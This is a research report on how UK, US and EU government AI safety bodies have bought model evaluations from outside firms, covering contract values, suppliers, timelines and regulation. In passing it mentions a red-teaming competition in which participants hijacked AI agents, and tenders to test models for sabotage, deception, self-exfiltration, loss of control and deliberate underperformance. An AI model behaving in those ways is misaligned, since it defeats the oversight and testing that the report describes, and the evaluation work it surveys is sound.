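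DSIT also uses intermediaries for other work. For the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by outside experts, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) sought an organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write it. An intermediary saves DSIT from running a separate competition for each person or small firm, and it can start quickly. Smarter Society began work 12 days after bidding closed, and Capgemini began after five weeks. Evaluators that contracted with DSIT directly waited longer, with Faculty starting after eight weeks, SpecOpsInc after 12 and Rethink Priorities after almost 15.

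The drawback of this speed is that outsiders cannot trace where the money goes. DSIT publishes a monthly list of its payments above £25,000, which includes suppliers but not their subcontractors. A bounty payment would have fallen below the threshold even if DSIT had made it directly. DSIT may know more, because its order forms include a schedule on "supply chain visibility", and a freedom of information request might reveal the names.

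### Who does the work for Rethink Priorities?

Rethink Priorities poses a similar problem, because a group it sponsors may be doing the work under its name. Rethink Priorities listed seven sponsored groups for 2023, including Apollo Research and Epoch, which studies trends in AI.

The order form for the smaller contract, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), lists one key subcontractor, Crystal Peak. The contract was for private "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute wanted each exercise to test a single skill needed for a cyberattack. The form does not describe Crystal Peak or say how much of the £545,000 it would receive.

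Apollo's absence from the form does not rule out its involvement. A sponsored project is often legally part of its sponsor, and its staff may be the sponsor's employees. In that case, DSIT would have had no reason to list Apollo as a subcontractor. The subject of the contract is better evidence that Apollo was not involved, because Apollo specialises in tests for deception and writing hacking exercises calls for quite different skills.

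The £5 million contract that Rethink Priorities UK signed in July 2025 is harder to judge. Apollo could have taken part, since it still had a fiscal sponsor at the time. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its sponsor to become a company, citing "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations. The contract also covers what models can do autonomously, which is closer to Apollo's interests. However, while Rethink Priorities was its sponsor, Apollo said on its donations page that it relied mainly on philanthropy. That would be surprising if Apollo had a £5 million government contract, although the page may predate the contract.

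No source names Apollo as the group doing the work. Rethink Priorities could be using its own researchers, Crystal Peak, another sponsored group or a mixture. The contract continues the cyber work of the smaller contract, so the team that did that work seems a better guess than Apollo.

### How much reached new organisations?

The share of the money that reached new organisations depends mainly on these hidden payments. Of the suppliers named in the contracts, only Gray Swan and Pattern Labs look like young evaluators. The calculation below starts with Gray Swan, and each later row adds a less certain case to the total.

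| Organisations counted as new | Money | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | £440,000 | 3% |
| Pattern Labs | £1,358,875 | 9% |
| Whoever does the work for Rethink Priorities | £6,903,875 | 48% |
| Everyone whom Smarter Society and Capgemini could have paid | £11,078,875 | 77% |

Without Pattern Labs, the last two figures would be 42% and 71%. The calculation counts SpecOpsInc as an established firm because DSIT did not class it as small or medium-sized. If SpecOpsInc is not an established firm, each figure rises by seven percentage points.

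The true share must be below the highest figure, because Smarter Society must have kept a fee and Capgemini would have charged for its consultants. Some of the fund probably also went to individuals or existing evaluators. The lowest figure is doubtful too, because it assumes that new organisations received nothing from a fund meant to buy outside evaluations.

Much of the uncertainty about new organisations' share comes from the £5 million contract for Rethink Priorities UK, which makes up 35% of the total, more than the two intermediaries received combined. If Rethink Priorities' own staff do most of that work, new organisations cannot have received much more than 40% of the money, even if the intermediaries passed on everything they received. If a group founded since 2023 does the work, new organisations' share is at least 38%. A statement from DSIT or Rethink Priorities about who does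 the work would narrow the range more than a full list of bounty winners.

The contract values are also uncertain. DSIT first estimated the Rethink Priorities UK contract at £2.5 million, then signed it at twice that value. The published figure may be a maximum, so DSIT could end up paying less. At £2.5 million, the contract would make up about 21% of the total, which would also be smaller.

### Short contracts and the end of the financial year

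The UK government's financial year ends on 31 March, and departments generally have to spend each year's budget before then. Start and end dates are available for five of the twelve contracts. Those with Smarter Society (23 weeks), Faculty (20 weeks) and Capgemini (15 weeks) all ended on 31 March 2025. SpecOpsInc's contract lasted seven weeks, although DSIT had chosen the company two months before the contract started.

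The fifth contract, for Rethink Priorities' hacking challenges, shows how the budget year affects a supplier. Bidding closed on 22 August 2024 and work was due to start on 3 December, but the two sides did not sign until 12 December. The work was meant to take six months, until 3 June 2025. Because of the delays in signing, part of it fell in a financial year for which DSIT had no confirmed budget, so DSIT added a break clause that let either side give a month's notice from 28 February and end the contract on 31 March.

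Spread evenly over six months, £545,000 comes to about £91,000 a month, which might pay for eight or nine specialists if each costs the employer around £10,000 a month. Because of the break clause, Rethink Priorities could count on only four months of this income, or about £363,000, when it assigned people to the work. DSIT did not use the clause, and the contract ran until 30 September. Its published value was still £545,000, so the monthly average fell to about £55,000. Rethink Priorities would have lost money if it had kept a full team on the project for the extra months.

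A small firm also has to pay its staff before DSIT pays the firm. Under Faculty's December 2024 order form, DSIT pays monthly in arrears. On those terms, a supplier that starts on 1 December sends its first invoice at the end of the month and may be paid at the end of January, after paying two months' wages. On a contract as short as SpecOpsInc's, the supplier could finish before the first payment arrived. Faculty also had to cover its own computing costs up to a limit that DSIT redacted.

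Insurance can be another obstacle. The contract for the hacking challenges called for employers' liability cover of £5 million, but DSIT accepted Rethink Priorities' existing cover of $2 million. A new firm might not have known it could ask for such an exception.

These conditions suit suppliers with other income. Deloitte can move its chemists to another client when a contract ends, and a non-profit with donors can keep its researchers on while it waits for the next tender. A start-up with one customer would have to hire people on short contracts, use freelancers or borrow, and under the standard terms it could not resell the results of its work. An evaluator founded in 2024 would have been unwise to rely on DSIT alone, even though DSIT was spending millions.

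The deadline probably made intermediaries more attractive to DSIT as well. By signing one contract with Smarter Society in October, it could set aside £2.3 million for evaluations and choose the tests later. The evaluators still had to finish by spring. Bounty applicants who heard on 19 January that their design had passed got eight weeks to build the test, and the institute hoped most would finish within four.

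### Purchases since late 2025

The most recent contracts are more varied, and some are borderline evaluation work. DSIT (2026) paid RAND Europe £348,959 to develop ways of spotting the risks that arise when operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power grids, start using advanced AI. RAND was one of the Taskforce's first partners in 2023, but this is the first published contract found with any part of RAND. The contract started a month after bidding closed and ran from 5 January to 6 July 2026, past the end of the financial year. DSIT can evidently avoid the delays and the March cut-off, at least for a smaller contract.

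The institute also buys services that support evaluations, but these purchases do not add to the number of evaluators. Find Tender's *AI Security Institute* records a contract for recruiting human participants, whom researchers need for baselines and for studies of how people use AI. In June 2026, DSIT (2026) gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue its security support.

The largest and longest contract went to the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national institute for measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) sets out a four-year programme worth £10.5 million, from April 2026 to March 2030. The laboratory is to help create new tools for testing AI, research good evaluation practice, especially for highly capable systems, and support companies that develop AI assurance products, which check that AI systems work as they should. DSIT awarded the contract directly,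 citing much the same technical grounds as it had for its early suppliers.

The government owns the National Physical Laboratory, so outside evaluators earn nothing from the award unless the laboratory passes some of the money on. The published targets include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events. These could bring work to private firms, but the contract details set no minimum for it. With about £2.6 million a year until 2030, the laboratory can hire permanent staff for its testing work, which a private evaluator on a 20-week contract could not safely do.

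## Did the US institute pay outside evaluators?

The US institute has paid outside evaluators, but it started two years after the UK and spent far less. Its two known orders for evaluation work, which both started in autumn 2025, total about $1.15 million. They went to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, and Analygence, a small contractor working in Maryland. The institute's better-known agreements, with AI developers and with the data company Scale AI, involve no reported federal payment.

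### Agreements without payment

The agreements that get the most press coverage give the institute access to models and are not purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024 and agreed to let the institute test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then the institute had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. A developer whose model the government will test for cyber and weapons risks may have less reason to hire a private firm to run the same tests.

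Membership of the institute's consortium does not appear to be a sale either, as no payment to members for taking part has turned up. Members work together on measurement, and NIST has since organised the consortium into six task groups on AI measurement science and evaluation. Joining may help an evaluator meet people at the institute.

The institute also signs cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation do research together. US law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. NIST announced one such agreement, with the UK Taskforce's 2023 partner OpenMined, in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

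The UK's DSIT bought tests from Gray Swan, while the US institute worked with the company on a research paper. Gray Swan had run a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, and they succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. The institute wrote in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it had contributed to the method of analysis and would receive competition data, including the participants' attack strategies, but it mentioned no payment.

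### How the Scale AI agreement works

In February 2025 the institute chose Scale AI, which mainly supplies training data to AI companies, as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. They work together under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), not a procurement contract.

The US institute and Scale AI's research lab design the tests together. Scale then runs them for any developer that volunteers, large or small. The developer sees the results and chooses whether to share them with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale presented this as a way for governments to avoid building their own costly testing facilities.

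Scale did not say who would pay for the tests. Developers presumably would, unless Scale tested their models for free in the hope of winning other business. Neither Scale nor FedScoop reported any federal money when the agreement began, and FedScoop reported none when the first product appeared in October 2026. No developer is publicly known to have had a model tested through the scheme.

That first product is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful ends, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model got roughly 67% right. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might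 be dangerous.

In 2025 Scale had mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible areas, but when it asked which national security topic to start with, the institute picked chemistry. The institute got a test on a subject it chose without any reported payment, while Scale presumably covered its own costs. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" for other subjects the government cares about. Scale seems to be investing in the prospect of government demand, though as an established company it did not need that demand to stay in business.

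### The paid contracts

The institute's first known purchases of evaluations came in August and September 2025. The table shows the most it could spend under each contract and how much it is known to have committed.

| Supplier | Start | Work | Maximum | Known orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | 18 August 2025 | Chemical and biological evaluations | $3,000,000, apparently shared among the five suppliers | $331,800 |
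| Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, Signature Science | 18 August 2025 | Chemical and biological evaluations | The same $3,000,000 | None found |
| Analygence | 1 September 2025 | Cyber evaluation tasks | $2,095,338 | $813,700 |

The five chemical and biological suppliers hold basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future government orders but do not oblige the government to place any. SecureBio signed its agreement on 14 August 2025 and received its only known order on 17 October, according to *Commerce Award*, a record compiled by Federal Compass, a company that tracks federal contracts.

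The five suppliers probably share the $3 million, since NIST gave a single total for all five in its award notice. Federal Compass lists the full amount for SecureBio alone, which could mean that each supplier has its own limit, but that would allow up to $15 million, one and a half times the institute's annual budget. The agreements run for one year, and the institute can extend them by up to four more. Over five years, $3 million would be $600,000 a year, or an average of $120,000 for each supplier, perhaps enough to employ one specialist.

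Analygence's order is larger and more definite. HigherGov (2025), another database of federal contracts, estimates that the order would employ about 13 people full time. The institute pays for hours worked rather than a fixed price for each task. It had committed the $813,700 by roughly December 2025, about a quarter of the way through the year-long order, so the final figure may be higher.

The 22 priced UK contracts from 2023 to 2025 total about £16.9 million, or $22 million at $1.30 to the pound. This is about 19 times the known US orders, but the UK figure counts the full value of each contract, while the US figure counts only orders. At full value, the US contracts total $5.1 million, and the UK total is still more than four times as large.

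Other parts of the US government may have bought model testing, but no other purchase with a published price has turned up. The closest case is a one-year contract that the Defense Department gave Scale AI in 2024 to develop a way of testing large language models, but FedScoop did not report the price. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, turned to the institute rather than a private evaluator. Under a partnership announced in 2026, the institute helps GSA develop ways to test AI systems before agencies use them.

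### Could a new evaluator have won this work?

A new evaluator had a fair chance of winning the chemical and biological work, because NIST opened the competition to everyone. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* described the work as a new requirement with no existing supplier. NIST published the first notice on 2 April 2025 and took bids until 17 June. It had not yet obtained the approvals it needed under President Trump's cost-cutting programme, the Department of Government Efficiency, and warned bidders that it would not cover their costs if it had to cancel.

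Most of the winners were established contractors. Battelle is a large research organisation, and Deloitte had already won the UK's chemistry and biology contracts. Signature Science, which belongs to the Southwest Research Institute, had been selling AI safety services since 2023 (Signature Science, 2025). It says it began when concern about misuse led agencies like NIST, as well as AI developers, to look for scientific help. If so, expected government demand was part of why an existing firm entered the field. But the company wrote this after winning its agreement, when it was easy to give NIST some of the credit, and it also named private customers.

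SecureBio comes closest to a specialist AI evaluator, and the institute does not seem to have been its first customer. In its review of 2025, SecureBio also listed projects for frontier AI companies and licences that let several of them use its tests. SecureBio (2026) described a later contract with the European Commission as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after the institute's, which suggests that it had developed its evaluation work without a major government contract. The institute's $331,800 order could still have helped it grow.

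The cyber work was much harder for a new organisation to win. NIST first looked for possible suppliers in a market research notice with a deadline of 31 January 2025. It wanted much the same things as DSIT, but also required staff with three to five years in cybersecurity. Suppliers also needed previous experience of assessing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, so an evaluator founded in response to the notice would not have qualified. Experience in testing whether AI models themselves are secure did not count.

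NIST then bought the work through an existing contract for cybersecurity and privacy support. Only companies already on this contract could compete. NIST reserved the order for small businesses and received two bids. The contract's number suggests that NIST set it up in fiscal year 2024, before the market research began. HigherGov lists no subcontracts, so Analygence apparently did not pass the work on to newer evaluators.

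### A budget of $10 million

The institute could not have bought much more without spending less on its own staff. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the institute, according to the explanatory statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The institute might therefore have received less than $10 million that year, but it could also have drawn on other parts of NIST's AI budget.

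There is no known official count of the US institute's staff for any year. If a technical employee costs about $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing or contracts. The UK institute has well over twice as many technical staff. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts the US budget at about an eighth of the UK's.

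A larger budget would not necessarily mean more work for outside evaluators. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the institute could use more money. He wanted it to recruit experts for "tours of duty" in government, since they could easily earn more in the private sector. That pay gap could also be a reason to hire private evaluators, but he did not say so.

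In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the institute $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. The bill is weak evidence of demand for would-be founders, who cannot tell whether it will pass or how much of the money would go to contractors.

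### Who did the 40 evaluations?

The institute has not said how many of the 40 or more evaluations it had completed by May 2026 involved outside contractors. In its announcement, NIST mentioned only government evaluators, who can take part in the tests and give feedback through a group of experts from several agencies.

Given the contract dates, evaluations before September 2025 cannot have used tasks built under the two known orders. These include the evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet published in November 2024, the institute's first joint evaluation with its UK counterpart. Later evaluations could have used tasks from Analygence or SecureBio, even if government staff ran the tests.

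The institute's other plans suggest that its staff normally run the tests themselves. NIST has advertised for people to design and carry out evaluations of biological AI models. In NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a market research notice from March, the institute looked for a company to host open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company would have to make new models available within a few business days and give the institute direct access to the chips. The institute would have less need for this if it planned to leave testing to contractors. The money would go to a computing firm rather than an evaluator. NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June 2026, but no record of one has turned up.

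The institute can also use outsiders' tests without commissioning them. For example, NIST estimated the cyber capability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws. It based other models' scores on more tasks, some of which Analygence may have built.

### After the change of name

The institute's name and remit changed in June 2025, but NIST continued the purchases already under way. It had begun the chemical and biological tender under the old name, as part of a mission to advance AI safety, and signed the agreements ten weeks after the change. NIST also went ahead with the cyber purchase, although it had justified it with President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

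A third planned purchase seems not to have gone ahead, as no contract for it has been found. In March 2025 NIST (2025) looked for suppliers to test models' ability to do software engineering and AI research, and to test for sabotage, deception and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. This was the planned work closest to what METR and Apollo Research do. The timing fits a shift towards more conventional security risks. But NIST gave suppliers only ten days to reply, so it may have found too few of them. It may also have lacked the money or decided to do the work itself.

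The institute's newer tasks have created other needs. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the institute to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and Congress directed NIST to compare US and Chinese AI capabilities and evaluate foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the institute can test them without an agreement with the developer, but it needs somewhere to run them.

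The institute has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has run the institute since. The institute has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

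Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the institute more money. It could also bring more secrecy, in which case future purchases might not appear in public records. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn questioned what role government testing has if developers are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators, as they agreed to do in the White House accord.

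The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that the companies choose the vendors who assess them. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Even the institute's small purchases may have ended. The first year of the chemical and biological agreements ended on 17 August 2026, and Analygence's order ended two weeks later. No extension or replacement has been found for either.

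## What did the European Commission buy?

The European Commission's AI Office has made one known purchase of evaluation work, through a six-part tender worth €9.08 million that it announced in May 2025. At least one supplier started in January 2026. The work runs until about the end of 2028, which is much longer than most contracts with the UK or US institute. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won the part on harm to society. The lead suppliers for the other four parts are unknown.

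### The six lots

The Commission divided the tender into six lots, and suppliers could bid for each one separately. The total budget comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by a consultant who helps organisations bid for EU contracts, lists the budget for each lot, and these add up to the same total.

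| Lot | Subject | Budget | Lead supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1,800,000 | FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2,000,000 | Unknown |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1,800,000 | Unknown |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1,200,000 | Unknown |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1,200,000 | Technopolis Group |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | €1,080,000 | Unknown |

Loss of control means that a model becomes too autonomous or deceptive for people to direct. The manipulation lot covers models that persuade people to do harmful things, and the sociotechnical lot covers wider problems such as discrimination and threats to free speech.

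The budgets are what the Commission planned to spend, and the final prices may be lower. The EU normally publishes an award notice with the winners, the prices and the number of bids, but none has turned up for this tender. Without it, we can't compare the number of bids with the 18 that DSIT received for its largest contract that summer.

The winner of lot 3 is the most useful name still missing, because the lot covers loss of control, which is METR and Apollo Research's field. If a young evaluator won it, that evaluator would have €600,000 a year for work that few other governments were buying.

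### What a supplier has to deliver

For each of the five risks, the supplier starts by running workshops with the AI Office. The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, requires these workshops to produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds. A risk model describes how an AI model could contribute to some harm. In the CBRN lot, for example, a scenario might follow a person with little training who wants to make a weapon, and identify the steps where expert advice would help most. A threshold would then set how much help from a model is too much.

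The supplier then has to find or build tests that show whether a model crosses the thresholds. It fits existing public tests into the risk model and develops new ones that only the Commission may see, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them. In a test for dangerous knowledge, the developer might want the model to do badly. The supplier also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template, which should make models easier to compare.

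During the contract, the AI Office can order more complicated evaluations when it needs them, including red teaming and uplift studies. Suppliers also have to brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and ways to draw out more of a model's capabilities in tests. The mix of tasks varies between lots.

The sixth lot is for software, help with cloud computing and a method for testing models as agents, for example when they operate a web browser. The AI Office could already run some tests of this kind. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (European Commission, 2025) reports that the office was one of three members of a network of government AI safety institutes to run agentic cyber tests in a joint exercise in July 2025. The new software would presumably let the office test more models on more subjects.

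The AI Office still has fewer people for this work than the UK institute, which has more than 100 technical staff. The office employed over 140 people in 2026, but only a little over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But 40 people cannot cover five kinds of risk and also supervise the developers, which may explain why the Commission wanted outside help even with cyber risks, where it was strongest.

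Unlike the UK and US institutes, the AI Office is a regulator, and it can use the tests to evaluate a model under the AI Act and restrict its sale. A developer facing such a restriction would probably challenge the test behind it. Suppliers therefore have more reason to document their thresholds and human baselines than they would for a research project, which leaves them less time to write new tests.

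### Eight months from notice to start

The tender became public on 2 May 2025, when MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported it. This was probably an advance notice, because the Future of Life Institute wrote around the same time that the office would "soon" look for contractors and that interested parties could sign up for details. Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that the full call was open by 17 July, that bids were due on 25 August, and that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology.

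Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) says that the sociotechnical project formally began with a first meeting in January 2026 and will continue to the end of 2028. The Commission must therefore have chosen the winner of that lot by January. FAR.AI announced its own win on 2 February but did not give a start date.

Bidders for the sociotechnical lot waited at least 18 weeks between the deadline and the first meeting, while the longest known wait for a DSIT evaluation contract was about 15 weeks. A new organisation without other income would have struggled to survive the Commission's wait. But anyone could read about the tender almost four months before bids were due, whereas outsiders could easily miss DSIT's competitions.

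### Who won

FAR.AI's team for the CBRN lot has six organisations. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI bid with SecureBio, which is the US institute's biology supplier, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Their three subcontractors are GovAI, a research centre for AI governance; Nemesys Insights, which specialises in CBRN threats; and Equistamp, which does the engineering for evaluations. SecureBio calls all six members of the consortium. The difference between bidders and subcontractors affects who gets the money and when, because subcontractors normally depend on the main suppliers to pay them.

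Most of these organisations seem to have come to evaluation from other work. FAR.AI has existed since 2022 and also runs workshops and fellowships for AI safety researchers. SecureBio came from biosecurity, and GovAI came from policy research. SaferAI's work on risk modelling is close to evaluation, but its role in the consortium does not show that it started as an evaluator. Nemesys Insights appears to be in the consortium for its knowledge of weapons. Equistamp is the most likely of the six to have begun as an evaluation business, since building evaluations is its whole contribution to it.

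For its part of the job, SecureBio will fit existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's risk model. It will then write new tests for threats that the existing ones miss, measure how human experts do on them, and build software for running them. An organisation founded to win this tender would have had no tests of its own and could have offered only the second, slower part of the work.

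The team for the sociotechnical lot looks more like the Commission's usual suppliers. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice, which gives developers voluntary guidance on complying with the AI Act. Its partners include TNO, a large Dutch applied research organisation; WIK-Consult, a German consultancy; and Spark, apparently a legal and policy consultancy. The team also has academic experts from Leiden and Oxford. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, is the only partner whose main business is testing, although it is better known for checking public bodies' algorithms than for testing frontier models.

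Technopolis's earlier work for the AI Office was on policy, but it now has to develop tests of general-purpose models. Government demand has therefore drawn an established firm into evaluation. FAR.AI also has a small part in a third lot, as a subcontractor that will do red teaming for the work on harmful manipulation.

The two lots with a known lead are worth €3 million, a third of the total. The winners of the other four could range from start-ups to defence contractors, so the 11 known suppliers may not be typical. The cyber lot and the agentic software would both suit a large technology firm.

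### How far €1.8 million goes

The budget for the CBRN lot works out at €600,000 a year, or €100,000 for each of the six organisations if they split it equally. That is probably less than the cost of one specialist. If a specialist costs an employer £10,000 a month, as in the earlier estimate for Rethink Priorities, and a pound is worth €1.15, the budget would pay for about four people across the whole consortium.

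The actual split is probably unequal, because FAR.AI has to manage the project and SecureBio has to build many of the tests, while GovAI may contribute only to the threat modelling. Even if the three subcontractors received nothing, the main members would average only €200,000 a year.

Uplift studies could strain the budget further. DSIT paid £220,000 (about €253,000) for one in early 2024, which is more than 40% of the consortium's annual budget. If the Commission orders several studies and expects the consortium to pay for them from the same €1.8 million, little will be left for private tests.

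At the same exchange rate, the whole tender is worth about £7.9 million, spread over three years. That is a little over half of what DSIT committed in its twelve contracts from July 2024 to July 2025. DSIT's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK is worth more than three times the CBRN lot.

The longer contract does have an advantage for small suppliers. An organisation with €100,000 a year until 2028 could offer one person a three-year job, which SpecOpsInc could hardly have done with seven weeks' work for DSIT. This might help an existing group keep a biologist or an engineer, but it would not be enough to start a new group.

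### "We're not applying"

In 2025, some people in AI safety apparently did not think of public tenders as a source of income. In *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, posted on two forums used by AI safety researchers, a consultant wrote that the EU was funding work they were qualified to do and that "we're not applying". By his account, AI tenders worth millions routinely went to the same consultancies, which knew the paperwork but not the subject. He offered to help AI safety organisations with their bids for free.

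The response seems to have been modest. Three people had expressed interest by the time he decided to hold a webinar. He scheduled it for 18 August, a week before the deadline, which left very little time to find partners and write a bid.

This is some evidence against the idea that evaluators were founded to win government contracts. Founders with that plan would have been watching for tenders and not needed a reminder on a forum. But the consultant is a weak source. He sold help with EU bids, so he had an interest in getting more people to apply, even if he charged nothing this time. He may also have known the forums' readers better than he knew the evaluators.

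Other evidence suggests he exaggerated. Rethink Priorities had been selling evaluation work to DSIT since early 2024, and 13 small or medium-sized firms bid for DSIT's largest contract in 2025. FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI did apply for the Commission's tender, and nothing suggests the post prompted them. Six organisations would have struggled to form a team in the last week, so they had probably started well before the webinar.

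He was partly right about who wins. A consultancy with a record of work for the AI Office won the sociotechnical lot, but an AI safety non-profit won the CBRN lot, though it is unclear how much competition it faced.

He also gave some rules of thumb for bidders, which are his own estimates rather than the Commission's official criteria. In his experience, an organisation with fewer than 15 people needs a partner, while one with more than 50 people and three years of operation can bid alone. Every bidder needs at least one substantial earlier project to show. By these estimates, most evaluators founded in 2024 or 2025 could not have bid alone, though they could have joined a larger team.

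### Could the tender have led anyone to found an evaluator?

The contract came too late to have led anyone to found an evaluator in 2023. The Commission announced it in May 2025, and the first known work began in January 2026, when an organisation founded in mid-2023 was already two and a half years old. FAR.AI started even earlier, before the UK set up its Taskforce.

A founder in 2023 could have expected a purchase like this. The EU was negotiating the AI Act that year, and a law on the most capable models would create a need for testers. But the AI Office did not exist until January 2024, and the Act entered into force only on 1 August 2024. A founder who forecast correctly in mid-2023 would have expected the money to arrive only in 2026 and to total about €3 million a year across all suppliers. This is a poor basis for a business plan unless other customers or donors cover the first two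 and a half years.

Founders may have been more optimistic than that. The UK had just announced £100 million for its Taskforce, and they might have assumed that the Commission, which acts for 27 countries, would spend at least as much. They might also have expected the AI Act to make developers buy evaluations, a much larger potential market than the Commission's own purchases. SaferAI is the partner most worth checking for such a motive, because it specialises in governance and risk modelling, which match what the AI Office later wanted. A grant application or launch announcement from the time that mentioned the AI Act would be good evidence. The 2026 announcements of the CBRN win do not mention what any of the partners expected when they started.

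The tender could have influenced foundings in 2025 more directly, but only 16 weeks passed between the first notice and the deadline for bids. It seems more likely that a new organisation would start up later to do part of the work, since the supplier of a three-year contract may find that it lacks a skill it needs.

### From buying evaluations to judging evaluators

No later AI Office tender for evaluations has turned up, although one may exist. Another tender from the same department was for two chatbots to advise the public and small businesses on EU digital law, according to the European Commission's specifications for CNECT/2025/OP/0095.

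On 15 July 2026 the AI Office held a workshop on how to score the qualifications and independence of the outside evaluators that developers hire. It had selected 20 organisations, partly for their record of good evaluations of general-purpose models, and experts from 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, among other things. The office wants evaluators to be free of financial, managerial or operational influence from the developer.

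This could be awkward for evaluators that earn most of their money from AI companies. SecureBio, for example, has licensed its tests to several AI companies. A Commission contract gives such an organisation some other income, but €100,000 a year would not make up for losing a large developer as a customer.

A score based on past work could also make it harder for new evaluators to enter the market, particularly if their early work is secret. The AI Office seems aware of this problem. In November 2026 it invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. One of the questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was how to give evaluators credit for work covered by confidentiality agreements. Suppliers of the private tests that the Commission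 has ordered face the same difficulty, because they cannot show those tests to future customers.

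## Do any laws oblige developers to hire outside evaluators?

The EU's AI Act obliges developers to evaluate their most capable models but lets them use their own staff. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 requires its signatories to use outside evaluators, but they can release a model without one if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the US, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, though auditing a company is different from testing a model. No evidence has emerged that any of these rules has led a developer to hire an evaluator it would not have hired anyway.

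### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red teaming. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

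The text of *Article 55* published by the Future of Life Institute doesn't mention outside evaluators. The Act's preamble mentions them only as an option. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A developer with good testers of its own can therefore meet the duty without hiring outside evaluators.

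A provider can follow an approved code of practice to show that it complies with Article 55. A provider that follows neither a code nor a European standard has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission might tell that provider that its internal tests are too weak, but Article 55 gives the Commission no explicit ground to require an outside evaluator.

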